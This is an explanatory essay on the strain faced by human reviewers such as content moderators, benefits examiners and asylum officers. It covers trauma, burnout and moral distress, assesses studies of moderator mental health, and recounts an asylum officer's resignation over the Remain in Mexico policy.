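# Recruiting and Retaining Human Reviewers for Stressful or Morally Difficult Oversight Work

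## The jobs, the kinds of strain and the ways staff leave

A human reviewer examines a case, a piece of content or the output of an AI system and can approve, change or block it, or escalate it to someone with more authority or to an outside body such as the police. Social media companies, benefits agencies, immigration services and AI developers all employ reviewers. Some of the work is unpleasant in ways that ordinary office work is not. The material can be disturbing, the rules can seem unjust to the person who applies them, and the reviewer may take the blame when a decision turns out badly. These are separate problems, but one job can involve all three.

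### One case from flag to appeal

Suppose a user of a video platform flags a clip of a man beating a boy. Software places the clip in a queue, and it is opened by a content moderator, a worker who decides whether material posted by users breaks the platform's rules. She can see the clip, its caption, the list of rules and perhaps some of the account's history, but she doesn't know who the man is, where the boy lives or what happened after the camera stopped. She has to judge whether the beating is real, whether the poster meant to celebrate it or expose it, and whether the rules make an exception for clips posted to expose abuse. Then she leaves the clip up, restricts it, removes it, or escalates it to a team that can contact the police if the boy seems to be in danger now.

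If she removes the clip, the person who posted it can appeal, and a colleague then reviews it afresh. An auditor may also re-check a sample of her decisions and score them against the answers the rules require. She is therefore accountable for applying the policy correctly, usually at speed. She will probably never find out whether the boy is safe.

Adjudicators, the officials who decide individual claims, start from an application instead of a flag. In the United States, a disability examiner in a state agency reads a claimant's medical records and work history, may order a medical examination, and decides whether the claimant meets the legal definition of disability. The examiner seldom meets the claimant. A claimant who loses can ask for reconsideration and then for a hearing before an administrative law judge. A wrongful refusal leaves a sick person without income, and a wrongful award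 spends public money.

An asylum officer meets the applicant and asks, often through an interpreter, for a detailed account of persecution. The officer has to probe that account for inconsistencies while the applicant relives the events. A supervisor checks the decision, and a case the officer does not grant may go to an immigration judge.

Reviewers of AI conversations read exchanges between people and a chatbot, typically ones that an automatic filter or a user has flagged. They judge whether the person broke the developer's rules, for instance by asking for help with a weapon, and whether the system responded as it should have. If the transcript contains a suicide plan or a confession of abuse, the reviewer must also decide from the text alone whether to escalate it.

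### Four kinds of strain

Researchers have several names for the effects of such work and sometimes use them interchangeably. Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms from exposure to what happened to other people. *The risk and resilience factors associated with secondary traumatic stress*, a scoping review about school staff, sets out the psychologist Charles Figley's definition, which covers the natural emotions and behaviours that follow from knowing about a traumatic event in the life of a significant other, including the stress of wanting to help. In severe cases the symptoms nearly match those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD): reliving the event, avoiding reminders of it, darker beliefs about oneself or others, and changes in arousal. The moderator who relives the beating while she puts her own son to bed, and who starts to avoid playgrounds, would be an example. However,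 Figley had helpers in mind. A moderator has no relationship with the boy in the clip and little power to help him, so applying the concept to her is an inference, though a natural one.

Reviewers can burn out without seeing gruesome material. The World Health Organization (2019), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, describes burnout as the result of "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed". Its three dimensions are exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. WHO classes it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. A disability examiner whose caseload never shrinks, who thinks of claimants as files and doubts that careful work makes any difference, fits the description even if every file is medically routine.

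*Compassion satisfaction, burnout, and secondary traumatic stress in UK therapists* describes secondary traumatic stress as an acute reaction that develops suddenly, and burnout as a reaction to the demands of any job. Questionnaires separate the two less clearly. *A Systematic Review of Job Demands and Resources Associated with Compassion Fatigue* covers four studies of mental health professionals that measured both with the same instrument, the Professional Quality of Life Scale. The correlations between the two scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.82, which means the scores shared between about 22% and 67% of their variance. An employer that finds high burnout scores in a moderation team therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether staff need less distressing material or fewer cases. The term "compassion fatigue" is also ambiguous. Figley offered it as a kinder name for secondary traumatic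 stress, according to *Secondary Traumatic Stress and Moral Injury in Maternity Care Providers*, and later writers extended it to include burnout.

Moral distress is the strain of being unable to do what one thinks is right. The ethicist Andrew Jameton (2017), in *What Moral Distress in Nursing History Could Suggest about the Future*, recalls how he came to define it in 1984. Nurses in his classes regretted having to perform painful procedures on patients they believed were beyond cure. A common example was suctioning patients on respirators who had spent weeks in intensive care and would not live to be discharged. An asylum officer faces the equivalent when she believes an applicant will be in danger at home but signs the refusal because a rule bars her from granting the claim.

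Jameton reports that critics of the idea of moral distress question whether the feeling differs from guilt or regret, whether doing the right thing is ever truly impossible, and whether nurses know what the right thing is or only firmly believe they do. The last objection matters most for adjudicators. An officer who is convinced that a refusal is wrong may understand the applicant's danger well or may have misread the law, and the strain could be just as bad either way. A survey of moral distress can therefore show how many staff hold such convictions, but not that the agency is wrong.

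Moral injury is the lasting harm that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is gravely wrong. Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009) developed the idea in *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* because they thought PTSD treatment focused on fear and threats to life and gave too little attention to guilt and shame. They did not propose a new diagnosis. In the studies of veterans they reviewed, exposure to atrocities was associated with reliving the events and avoiding reminders of them, but apparently not with hyperarousal, the state of constant alert that fear produces. Taking part seemed to do more damage than watching. One study found more PTSD symptoms among Vietnam veterans who had killed in light combat than among those who had seen heavy combat but not killed. If the asylum officer later learns that the man she refused died after his return,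 and from then on cannot think of herself as a decent person, her moral distress has become something closer to moral injury.

It is uncertain how far the evidence from soldiers applies to desk work. An examiner or officer who signs a refusal takes an active part in the outcome, whereas a moderator mostly watches. Griffin (2019), in *Moral injury*, cites a definition from Litz and colleagues that also includes learning about such acts, which suits reviewers well. Yet in 2009 Litz and colleagues noted that researchers had still to examine the separate effects of learning about atrocities or failing to prevent them. Specialists also disagree on the definition. Griffin describes an older account by Jonathan Shay, in which the injury comes from a betrayal of justice by a person in authority when the stakes are high. Shay's account would trace an officer's injury to the leaders who made the rule,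 while the definition from Litz and colleagues would trace it to her own act of signing the refusal.

One way to tell the four kinds of strain apart is to ask what would end them. Less exposure should help with secondary traumatic stress, and a smaller caseload with burnout. Moral distress calls for a change to the rule, or permission to hand the case to someone else. None of these changes would end moral injury, because it concerns something already done. The test is rough because one cause can contribute to several kinds of strain. For example, Jameton lists short-staffing, an obvious source of burnout, among the organisational problems that go with frequent moral distress.

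### Leaving, protesting and doing less

People who feel or expect such strain can choose not to apply for the job. Those already in it can leave, refuse a particular case or duty while keeping the job, or stay and make less effort, for instance by accepting whatever decision the software suggests.

Much of the vocabulary for these choices comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving without trying to fix what is wrong, voice means speaking up to get it fixed, and loyalty is the attachment that inclines a person to stay and try to improve things. Hirschman later explained that he had generally treated exit as requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty was present, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. On that reasoning, people leave when they have somewhere else to go and little attachment to the place, and they speak up when they think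 somebody might listen and either care about the place or cannot easily leave.

Hirschman was writing about customers as well as members of organisations. A firm usually has a reason to respond when its customers' preferences change, but employees are in a different position. *Hirschman and Voice*, a chapter on applying his terms to employment, stresses that employers' power over employees needs closer scrutiny. A moderator who quits gives up her wages, and one who complains may be complaining to the person who renews her contract. When exit and voice could both harm her, quietly doing less becomes more attractive. Later researchers added this response to Hirschman's scheme and called it "neglect". The encyclopedia entry *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* lists several workplace studies, including Caryl Rusbult and David Lowery's 1985 study of how dissatisfied US federal employees responded.

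Hirschman argued that people who found it hard to join something put off admitting their doubts, but may protest with unusual force once they can no longer suppress them. His example was immigrants to the United States. By extrapolation, an asylum officer who trained for months to protect refugees might behave similarly, while a temporary moderator might simply leave. Hirschman also observed that voice weakens badly when an organisation's most valuable members are the ones who leave. If the examiners who understand a rule best are the first to resign over it, the agency loses the people most able to explain what is wrong with it. Their departure then makes the remaining staff quieter, which management can mistake for contentment.

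Refusing a task can fit more than one category in this scheme. An officer who declines a case and gives her reasons is using voice, while a moderator who skips the worst clips in the queue and tells nobody is closer to withdrawing. Jameton's list of questions for a nurse with an objection applies almost unchanged to reviewers: whom to approach first, whether to keep asking, and when an order is so problematic that she should refuse it.

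Staff may reduce their effort without intending to leave. *Quiet Quitting among Nurses Increases Their Turnover Intention*, a survey of 629 nurses in Greece, compared "quiet quitters", who do little more than the job requires, with the rest. Among the quiet quitters, 49.9% often thought about leaving, compared with 26.8% of the others. This association is clear, but it does not establish that one caused the other. About half of the quiet quitters did not report often thinking about leaving. A review team's decisions could therefore become much less careful while its staffing numbers still looked healthy.

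### Counting departures and ranking the evidence

The usual measure of departures is the attrition rate, the number of staff who leave in a year divided by the average number employed. If a team starts the year with 104 people and ends it with 96, the average is 100, so if 19 people leave, the rate is 19%. The Social Security Administration, which runs the US disability programme, tracks this rate for examiners in the state agencies.

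The single figure doesn't show who left. If 60 of those 100 people are experienced staff and all of them stayed, the 19 leavers came from the 40 or so newer ones, and the team is losing nearly half of its recruits. If all 19 were experienced, the rate would be the same, but the team would have lost almost a third of its experienced staff. The figure also includes retirements and dismissals unless the employer separates them from resignations.

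Most studies of strain at work do not record departures. Many measure symptoms, which are the weakest evidence of why people leave, because a person with severe symptoms can stay to pay the rent and a healthy one can resign for a better offer. Symptoms still matter in themselves, and an employer has reason to prevent them even if nobody resigns.

*Exploring the Predictors of Nurses' Turnover Intentions Through Neural Network Modeling*, a study of Lithuanian nurses, calls intention to quit, a survey answer about plans to leave, the most immediate indicator of actual departure, but acknowledges a notable gap between the two. Answers also vary with the question asked. *Beyond Care*, a review of research on oncology nurses, includes a Swedish study in which 34.6% had considered leaving their job, but it also gives a figure of 8.2% for nurses with a strong intention to leave oncology within a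 year. The same review links high moral distress to intention to leave, which is weaker evidence than a link to actual departure. *Biopsychosocial and Occupational Health of Emergency Healthcare Professionals* pools three studies and estimates that 62.1% of emergency staff intended to leave. The confidence interval ran from 37% to 84%, and the studies disagreed so much that the average means little. Such a figure does not predict that most of the workforce will leave within a year.

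In the most direct check, *Does Turnover Intention Matter?*, Cohen, Blake and Goodman (2016) compared intention to leave with actual turnover across 180 US federal agencies. They found that the two were distinct and were predicted by different variables. They advised public managers to look at their agency's demographics and management practices instead of its overall intention rate. Because they compared agencies, their results don't show whether an individual who says she will leave is more likely to do so, and studies that follow individuals tend to find a moderate link. The agency results do suggest caution about ranking whole teams by their survey answers.

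Recorded departures are better evidence still, because they capture what people did, but they do not establish why. If attrition falls after an agency raises pay, the cause could be the pay or a local recession that left examiners with few other jobs to take. The best evidence comes from a trial in which an employer introduces a measure, such as an exposure limit (a cap on the time a reviewer spends on distressing material), for randomly chosen staff and compares them with the rest. The outcome measured matters as much as the design. A trial that measures mood after an afternoon of moderation can give good evidence about mood, but rather little about who will still be in the job a year later.

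Nearly all of this evidence also comes from people who took the job. Attrition rates don't count people who read the advertisement and decided against the job, and surveys of current staff miss those who have already left, who may well have been under the most strain.

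## Harm from distressing material

The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, allows for the possibility that viewing distressing material at work can harm people who are in no danger themselves. A diagnosis of PTSD requires a qualifying event, known as Criterion A, and one way to meet it is "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of traumatic events. The manual's examples are first responders who collect human remains and police officers who repeatedly encounter details of child abuse. Exposure through films, television or pictures counts only if it is part of the person's work. A content moderator who reviews abuse videos for a living can therefore meet Criterion A, though she must also have the symptoms to be diagnosed with PTSD.

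### How watching can cause trauma symptoms

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study of moderators, explains the harm through fear learning. People who directly experience a trauma learn to fear whatever was present at the time, so a sound or a street can later set off memories, a racing heart and an urge to get away. People also learn fear by watching others get hurt. This is usually helpful. For example, someone who sees television footage of a serious accident at a badly designed junction may take more care there. Both kinds of learning involve the amygdala, a brain structure central to fear. For the moderator who watched the beating, a boy's voice or a playground may trigger the fear. Avoiding playgrounds brings relief, but it also keeps her from learning that they are harmless, so the fear can persist.

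For *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 people from eight countries who moderated child sexual abuse material. Images from work came back to them around children and during sex with their partners. A couple of them avoided children, especially when a child might become upset. One was afraid to sleep and slept only two or three hours a night for a week. Moderators commonly coped by shutting down emotionally, which seemed to take a few months to learn. Some said at first that the job did not affect them, but they always described a past or present difficulty when questioned further. The interviewers did not use diagnostic questions, so the findings describe what the symptoms are like but cannot show how common they are.

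There are reasons not to expect PTSD in most moderators. Gauthier and colleagues note that few people who go through a potentially traumatic event develop the disorder (they cite 4%), and that learning fear by observation is less likely to cause lasting illness than a direct physical threat. Moderation differs, however, in the quantity of exposure. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) cites a platform whose moderators had to review 900 videos a day at about 15 seconds each.

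### The University of Washington study

Gauthier and colleagues studied two samples between June 2021 and August 2024. They reached the larger one, 166 moderators, by emailing contractors of a major technology company in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The average respondent was about 28 years old and spent three hours a day on potentially distressing material. Two-thirds handled material involving physical or sexual abuse of children. Respondents reported an average of 13 unwanted memories of their work in the previous two weeks.

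On the questionnaires, 25.9% of respondents scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% above the cut-off for probable depression. Physical symptoms, such as headaches or stomach trouble, were at least moderate for 68.7%, and 18.3% drank at hazardous levels. The paper also gives a probable PTSD rate of 47.8%, which is the same 43 people as a share of the 90 respondents who reported a qualifying trauma, rather than of all 166.

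The smaller sample came from the Seattle area and consisted of 19 moderators and a comparison group of 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see disturbing material. The two groups were similar in age, income, education and working hours. All 45 filled in questionnaires and had clinical interviews, and the researchers repeated both three months later.

| First assessment, US sample | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) | Difference |
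|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% | not significant |
| Current PTSD, interview | 5.3% (1 person) | 0% | too few cases to judge |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% | not significant |
| Current mood disorder, interview | 15.8% (3 people) | 0% | p = 0.04 |
| Major depression at some time in life, interview | 57.9% | 26.9% | p = 0.036 |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms | 89.5% | 50.0% | p = 0.006 |
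| Hazardous drinking | 10.5% | 38.5% | p = 0.036 |

Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. This is a reason for caution about the 25.9% in the international sample, where there were no interviews. Gauthier and colleagues compare their rates with general-population figures of 0.2% to 8.4% for PTSD over a year, but those figures come from diagnostic surveys, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap.

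The study's largest effect is also weaker than it looks. Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the comparison group's, with averages 1.5 standard deviations apart (d = 1.50, where 0.8 is conventionally large). But the moderators averaged only 5.61 on a scale that runs to 80. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which meant all 19 moderators but just one comparison worker. The other 25 comparison workers appear to have counted as zeros, so much of the gap may reflect who had a qualifying trauma rather than how ill the two groups were.

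The moderators' risk of a current mood disorder was 8.22 times that of the comparison group, but this figure is based on three cases among the moderators and none in the comparison group. Their risk of ever having had major depression was 2.15 times as high. That finding involves more people, but some of the episodes may have come before the job. With so many outcomes and so few participants, a few results near p = 0.04, including the comparison workers' heavier drinking, could easily be due to chance.

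After three months the two groups still differed in interviewer-rated PTSD severity (d = 1.21), and again one moderator met the criteria for a diagnosis. The groups no longer differed in mood disorders or depression scores, and the difference in physical symptoms was no longer significant. Some symptoms persisted, but as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, the study cannot show that moderation caused them, because nobody assessed the participants before they started the job. Microsoft funded the study but, according to the paper, had no part in its design or analysis.

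### A survey of African moderators and one at a single employer

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, found far higher distress. The study surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta's or TikTok's platforms through contractors. It used the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about distress over the past week. Scores of 10 or less are healthy, 20 or more indicate moderate-to-severe distress, and 25 or more indicate severe distress. The average score was 21.9. About 55% of the moderators scored 20 or more, including 35% who scored 25 or more. About two-thirds said they saw distressing content several times a day.

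Distress seemed to differ by platform. Among Meta's moderators, 78% were at least moderately-to-severely distressed. The paper gives 47% for TikTok, but this appears to cover only former staff. The separate counts for current and former TikTok staff (14 of 44 and 16 of 34) combine to 38%. The comparison is unfair to Meta in any case, because every Meta respondent had left the job. The researchers did not recruit Meta's current moderators because a press investigation had recently exposed the secret site where they worked, and taking part might have brought them under scrutiny.

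In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) gave the same questionnaire to moderators at an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry, and 160 of roughly 200 responded. The average score was 10.7, about half the African figure, and 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range. Only 28.7% saw something distressing every day, while 44% saw it less than monthly or never. Of the 89 who had moved to moderation from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved.

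Abdelkadir and colleagues also found that former moderators were more distressed than current ones, though they compared the two groups directly only among TikTok staff. The 34 who had left averaged 21.1 on the CORE-10 and the 44 still working averaged 17.2, a moderate difference (d = 0.49, p = 0.035). The difference on the wellbeing scale was not statistically significant. They interpret the higher distress as lasting trauma.

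Their regression on all 134 respondents supports a less certain reading. As the paper describes the variables, the baseline is a former moderator who has no other job. Current moderators scored 3.7 points lower than that baseline, and former moderators with another job scored 4.1 points lower. So former moderators who had found other work were about as distressed as current ones, and the extra distress was concentrated among those who had left and were unemployed. Trauma may keep them out of work, or unemployment may distress them, especially if they moved to another country for the moderation job. Time since leaving made no significant difference, which is some evidence against steady recovery, but respondents answered the survey only once.

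### Exposure or working conditions?

The studies appear to disagree about whether the amount of exposure matters more than working conditions. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the risk does not come from the "dose" of exposure alone, and emphasise organisational context and how individuals respond. The Spence surveys found more distress in people who saw distressing material daily. One of them, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), was an open online survey that 213 moderators started and 167 finished.

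| Study | Exposure and distress | Conditions and distress |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, international sample | Hours a day: 0.09 for PTSD (p = 0.32), 0.10 for depression (p = 0.17) | Better workplace culture: −0.06 for PTSD (p = 0.54), −0.16 for depression (p = 0.03) |
| Gauthier and colleagues, US sample | Hours a day: 0.06 for PTSD (p = 0.74), 0.17 for depression (p = 0.25) | Better workplace culture: −0.11 for PTSD (p = 0.56), −0.32 for depression (p = 0.03) |
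| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 0.90 CORE-10 points for each step up a seven-step frequency scale (p = 0.016) | Each step up in length of service: 0.91 points (p = 0.20); no survey measure of pay or management |
| Spence and DeMarco | Daily exposure: 4.49 CORE-10 points above weekly or monthly, 4.68 above less frequent exposure (both p = 0.006) | Not in the same model |
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | More distress with daily exposure (F = 6.04, p < 0.01), no longer significant after adding conditions | Less distress with supportive colleagues and feedback on the work's value, more with guilt about breaks |

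The figures for Gauthier and colleagues are standardised, so 0.10 means that exposure one standard deviation higher is associated with symptoms a tenth of a standard deviation higher. They cannot be compared directly with the CORE-10 points in the other rows.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Gauthier and colleagues asked international moderators how many hours they spent on distressing material, and the most common answer was two, possibly because employers capped the hours. It is hard to infer much about the difference between none and eight hours from a comparison of two with four, and the researchers warn that a stronger relationship could appear at longer hours. The US regressions included people with almost no exposure, but the PTSD analysis had only 35 participants and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

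Their model may also understate the effect of exposure because it includes both hours and the frequency of intrusive memories, along with the distress those memories cause. If longer hours lead to PTSD by making these memories worse, holding the memories constant removes that part of the effect. Distress about intrusive memories had the strongest relationship with PTSD among the work-related factors (0.49 in the international sample), but such distress is itself part of PTSD. The same problem affects negative thoughts such as "I am a failure", which had coefficients of 0.39 to 0.74 across the two samples. These thoughts also predicted symptoms three months later, so they may be early warnings, but they are not working conditions.

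The two studies that compared exposure frequency with CORE-10 scores give fairly similar results. In the African study, moving from rare exposure to exposure several times a day adds about 5.4 points, if the steps between frequency levels are treated as equal. Spence and DeMarco found a difference of 4.7 points between daily and infrequent exposure. They describe a dose-response effect, but almost all of the increase in their data came with daily exposure, and the weekly or monthly group was barely more distressed than the group with less exposure.

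However, exposure alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two samples. The African sample's average is 11.2 points higher, about twice the difference that either study associates with heavy exposure. Harsh working conditions could account for much of the rest. Abdelkadir and colleagues describe such conditions at length in their interviews, but their survey did not measure pay, managers' behaviour or expired work permits, so the regression cannot estimate how much each contributes. Differences in who answered the surveys could also account for some of the gap.

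In *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, the effect of exposure was no longer statistically significant once the model included supportive colleagues, feedback and guilt about breaks. The paper concludes that a good working environment protects moderators. That may be right, but people with heavier exposure might work in less supportive teams. Distress could also make someone feel guilty about breaks, and the paper raises the similar possibility that trouble disengaging from work is a symptom. To show protection, researchers would need to find that exposure does less harm to people with good support, which adding support as another predictor doesn't test.

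The same caution applies to workplace culture in the Washington study. Depressed people may judge their employers more harshly, and neither culture nor hours at the first assessment predicted PTSD or depression scores three months later. This evidence is too weak to choose between the explanations. Daily exposure is associated with more distress in three surveys, and none of the results gives employers reason to think that longer hours would be safe in a friendly team.

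### Who answers the surveys

Spence and DeMarco recruited moderators through their employer, whose trust and safety staff passed on the survey link. The company also approved the final paper. The answers were anonymous, but some moderators may still have worried about what their employer would see. The high response rate limits the error from missing responses. About 39 of the 160 respondents were in the moderate-to-severe range, so the true share among all 200 staff would be about 20% if none of the 40 who didn't respond were that distressed, and about 40% if all of them were. Even the upper figure is well below the African rate, but it comes from only one company, and a company willing to allow the research may treat its staff better than most.

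Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through online groups of African moderators, with help from group members. This probably reached people who would never have trusted a survey sent by their employer. It may also have attracted those with the strongest grievances or the worst symptoms, and nobody knows how many people saw the recruitment flyer and did not respond. Several of the researchers were former moderators, which helped them understand the work and gave them a personal connection to the issue.

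The emails in the Washington study fall somewhere between these approaches, and it isn't entirely clear whom they reached. About half of the international respondents said they worked for neither a major technology company nor a vendor, which is surprising because they were contacted through contractors. The accuracy of psychological questionnaires is a further difficulty. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies that checked it in related occupations and found serious gaps for regions where review work is common. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite evidence that the longer version of the CORE-10 is acceptable in Kenya, but their sample covered 12 countries.

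The best-known figure on moderators' health comes from a lawsuit that former Facebook moderators brought against Meta and Sama, the contractor that had employed them. Abdelkadir and colleagues quote a December 2024 report in *The Guardian* that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. The diagnoses were part of the moderators' evidence. A clinician's diagnosis is more informative about an individual than a questionnaire score, and the companies can challenge it in court. But people who join a lawsuit over psychological harm are likely to be among the worst affected, and the examinations were done to support their claims. The figure is good reason to believe that many people became seriously ill, but dividing it by the number of claimants would not give a rate for moderators in general.

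Surveys of current staff have the opposite weakness, since they miss people who have left. Suppose a company hires 100 moderators and 30 develop severe symptoms. Within a year, 20 of those 30 leave, along with 10 of the other 70. A survey of the 70 who remain would find severe symptoms in 10, or 14%, although the job had affected 30% of those who started. A survey of the 30 who left would find severe symptoms in 20, or 67%. This difference would appear even if nobody's health had changed after leaving, so selective departure could produce a gap like the one among TikTok moderators with or without lasting harm.

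Long service is hard to interpret for the same reason. Spence and colleagues suggest that the people who stay for years may be those the work affects least. In the African survey, longer service was associated with lower wellbeing, though not with significantly higher distress, so staying doesn't seem to be a reliable sign of resilience.

### From symptoms to resignations and sick leave

The evidence that symptoms lead moderators to resign is weak. The surveys measured how people felt, and the Washington follow-up tracked symptoms, not employment. Most of the evidence on departures is testimony. One moderator told Spence and colleagues that turnover was higher among people who reviewed child sexual exploitation or terrorism than among those who reviewed bullying, election misinformation or adult nudity. This is consistent with disturbing material driving people out, but it is one person's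 impression, and the teams may have differed in pay, targets or management.

Research on volunteer moderators, which Spence and colleagues also cite, has linked quitting to a lack of support and to a mismatch between a moderator's values and the community's. However, volunteers lose no wages by leaving. Many of the African moderators had moved to another country for work that recruiters had misrepresented. They found it too expensive to move again, which could keep them in the job however bad their symptoms were.

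Sick leave might show harm earlier than resignations, but here too the evidence is mostly anecdotal. One interviewed moderator took two or three days off after seeing an image they could not get out of their mind. Another reported long periods off sick after starting the job, and too little energy to stay awake at work. At the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed, 9.4% said that the wellbeing service had led them to take fewer sick days, but the researchers had no attendance records to check this against. Spence and colleagues also cite research showing increased absence among police who investigate online child exploitation. These police are a comparable group, but they have much more power to act on what they see.

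Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court ruling, which Reuters reported in January 2024, that a Facebook moderator's mental illness was work-related. The ruling matters for that person's claim and perhaps for similar ones, but a single case cannot show how much sick leave the work causes or how many people quit afterwards.

Moderators told Spence and colleagues that staff often left when they had children or were planning to, because they expected the work to become harder to bear. Employers would probably record these departures as family-related, which may obscure their link to the distressing material.

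## Decisions that staff believe are wrong

Asylum officers routinely turn people away, including some who are in real danger but do not qualify for protection. In 2019 Douglas Stephens, an officer in San Francisco, discussed at length with a senior colleague why a new kind of interview felt so much worse than their usual refusals. His written testimony to Congress, *Humanitarian Aspects of the United States Migratory Crisis* (2019), describes how a rule change led him to refuse the work and others to leave. It is one man's account, and he wanted Congress to end the policy, but it covers every step from the first instruction to his resignation.

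### From instruction to objection

The new interviews were part of the Migrant Protection Protocols, usually called "Remain in Mexico", which the Trump administration introduced in January 2019. Under this policy, the government sent non-Mexican migrants who arrived at the southern border back to Mexico to wait for their immigration hearings. If migrants told border agents they were afraid to return to Mexico, an asylum officer from U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) had to interview them.

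The officers' formal task was still to judge how much danger a person faced, but the standard of proof had changed. Stephens explains that an ordinary asylum claim can succeed if the chance of persecution is about one in ten. The bar is lower still in a "credible fear" screening, the quick interview that decides whether someone at the border gets a full hearing. Under Remain in Mexico, applicants had to show that persecution or torture was more likely than not. If an officer thought a man had a 30% chance of being persecuted, that would be more than enough in an ordinary asylum interview, but under the new policy the officer had to send him back. Officers would face this conflict even if everybody applied the rule honestly.

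Local 1924, a union branch for USCIS staff in the Washington area and abroad, pointed out in a June 2019 court brief that the higher standard had traditionally been used in full hearings before immigration judges, where applicants have lawyers, time to prepare and a right to appeal. The new interviews could take place by telephone, without a lawyer, and no judge could review the result.

Officers also lost much of their discretion. Nobody Stephens spoke to had got a decision in an applicant's favour approved, and he wrote that supervisors in San Francisco reversed the few that officers made. In one of his own interviews, Stephens concluded that a man had been harmed because he belonged to a group that the law might protect. A supervisor told Stephens that he could not decide in the man's favour on that ground and should stop asking about it. In Vox's *civil servants say they are being used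 as pawns*, another officer described signing a form saying that a migrant was unlikely to be persecuted in Mexico, although the officer thought the man might well be murdered there.

The Intercept's *An Asylum Officer Speaks Out Against the Trump Administration's "Supervillain" Attacks*, an interview with an anonymous officer, reports that about 5% of the applicants interviewed got out of the programme. USCIS defended the policy as lawful. In Courthouse News's *Former US Asylum Officer Slams 'Remain in Mexico' Program*, a spokesperson said the agency would not return anyone who met the standard. That may have been true, but it didn't address the objection of officers who thought the standard itself was wrong.

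The San Francisco officers had raised their objections before they conducted these interviews. At two training sessions about four months apart, they questioned whether the programme was legal, whether their office had jurisdiction, and whether taking part was consistent with their duties as officials and licensed lawyers. According to Stephens, local managers seemed sympathetic but had no answers, and they went through nearly the same slides at the second session as at the first.

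Managers then tried a rota of volunteers, which let objectors avoid the interviews without refusing an order. There were soon more interviews than volunteers could handle, so the work became compulsory, and overtime on nights and weekends later became mandatory too. Stephens wrote that the Los Angeles office could still rely on volunteers.

### Refusing, transferring or staying

Stephens conducted five interviews over two days, then refused on 8 August 2019 to do any more. He had recently applied for promotion to supervisor. Managers began disciplinary proceedings for insubordination, and on 12 August he emailed them a memo. The American Immigration Lawyers Association later posted it without his name as *Email from Asylum Officer to USCIS Management* (2019).

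Stephens's main legal argument was that the statute sets out two procedures for people arriving at the border and that the government was using the wrong one. He acknowledged that he had no authority to declare the programme illegal on the agency's behalf, but noted that no judge had made a final ruling that it was legal. His last objection was moral. He wrote that officers would still be complicit in returning people to an unsafe place even if the government fixed every legal fault. He later testified that he would probably have waited for a court if the only problem had been a narrow legal question that judges were already considering.

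He never received a reply. Colleagues told him that managers used the next staff meeting to stress that the interviews were mandatory. Through the union he reached the office of Senator Jeff Merkley, who was investigating the asylum system. He then sent the memo to all his San Francisco colleagues and left the agency on 31 August.

Most of his colleagues got out of the interviews more quietly. Some volunteered for otherwise unpopular assignments to stay off the interview schedule. A number had quit over the policy before his turn came. He had the impression that most of those who left the office moved elsewhere within USCIS, often without giving the reason, to protect their careers. One person took a demotion to leave sooner. He knew of only one officer who had refused the interviews and stayed at the asylum office.

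These transfers would not show up in the attrition rate for USCIS as a whole, although the asylum office had lost the officers. Even in a separate figure for the office, they could easily look like ordinary career moves. Neither Stephens nor Michael Knowles, a long-serving asylum officer and union official, had a count, but Knowles's account gives some support to Stephens's impression. Knowles said that USCIS never saw a mass exodus of staff quitting in protest during the first Trump administration, but that many colleagues quietly found other places to work.

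Stephens's claim that he hadn't met a single officer who supported the interviews should be treated with more caution. He had been in touch with about two dozen officers from four offices, and many of them had contacted him because of his memo or the press coverage. Officers who found the policy acceptable would have had little reason to contact him.

The officer who spoke to The Intercept was horrified by the policy but stayed, describing the work as "harm reduction" and asking who would fill the position otherwise. USCIS officers could still interview migrants thoroughly, for example by asking whether smugglers had forced them into sex or labour, because trafficking victims qualified for an exception to another new asylum restriction.

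### The union's objections and the 2023 rule

A staff member who objects publicly risks discipline, but a union can make the same argument in its own name. Local 1924 filed its brief as an amicus curiae, an outside party that offers a court its views. It argued that its members' legal duty conflicted with their leaders' directives, and that they "did not sign up" to run such a programme. The union gave members some protection by using only public information and stating that the brief had no connection with their official roles.

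Later in 2019 the union's national body, Council 119, filed another brief, against a near-total ban on asylum at the southern border. Homeland Security Today quoted Knowles as saying that he knew of no asylum officer who thought the ban was right. The union represented about 700 refugee and asylum officers at the time. Its briefs are good evidence of organised opposition, but not of how many of those officers would have refused to apply the ban.

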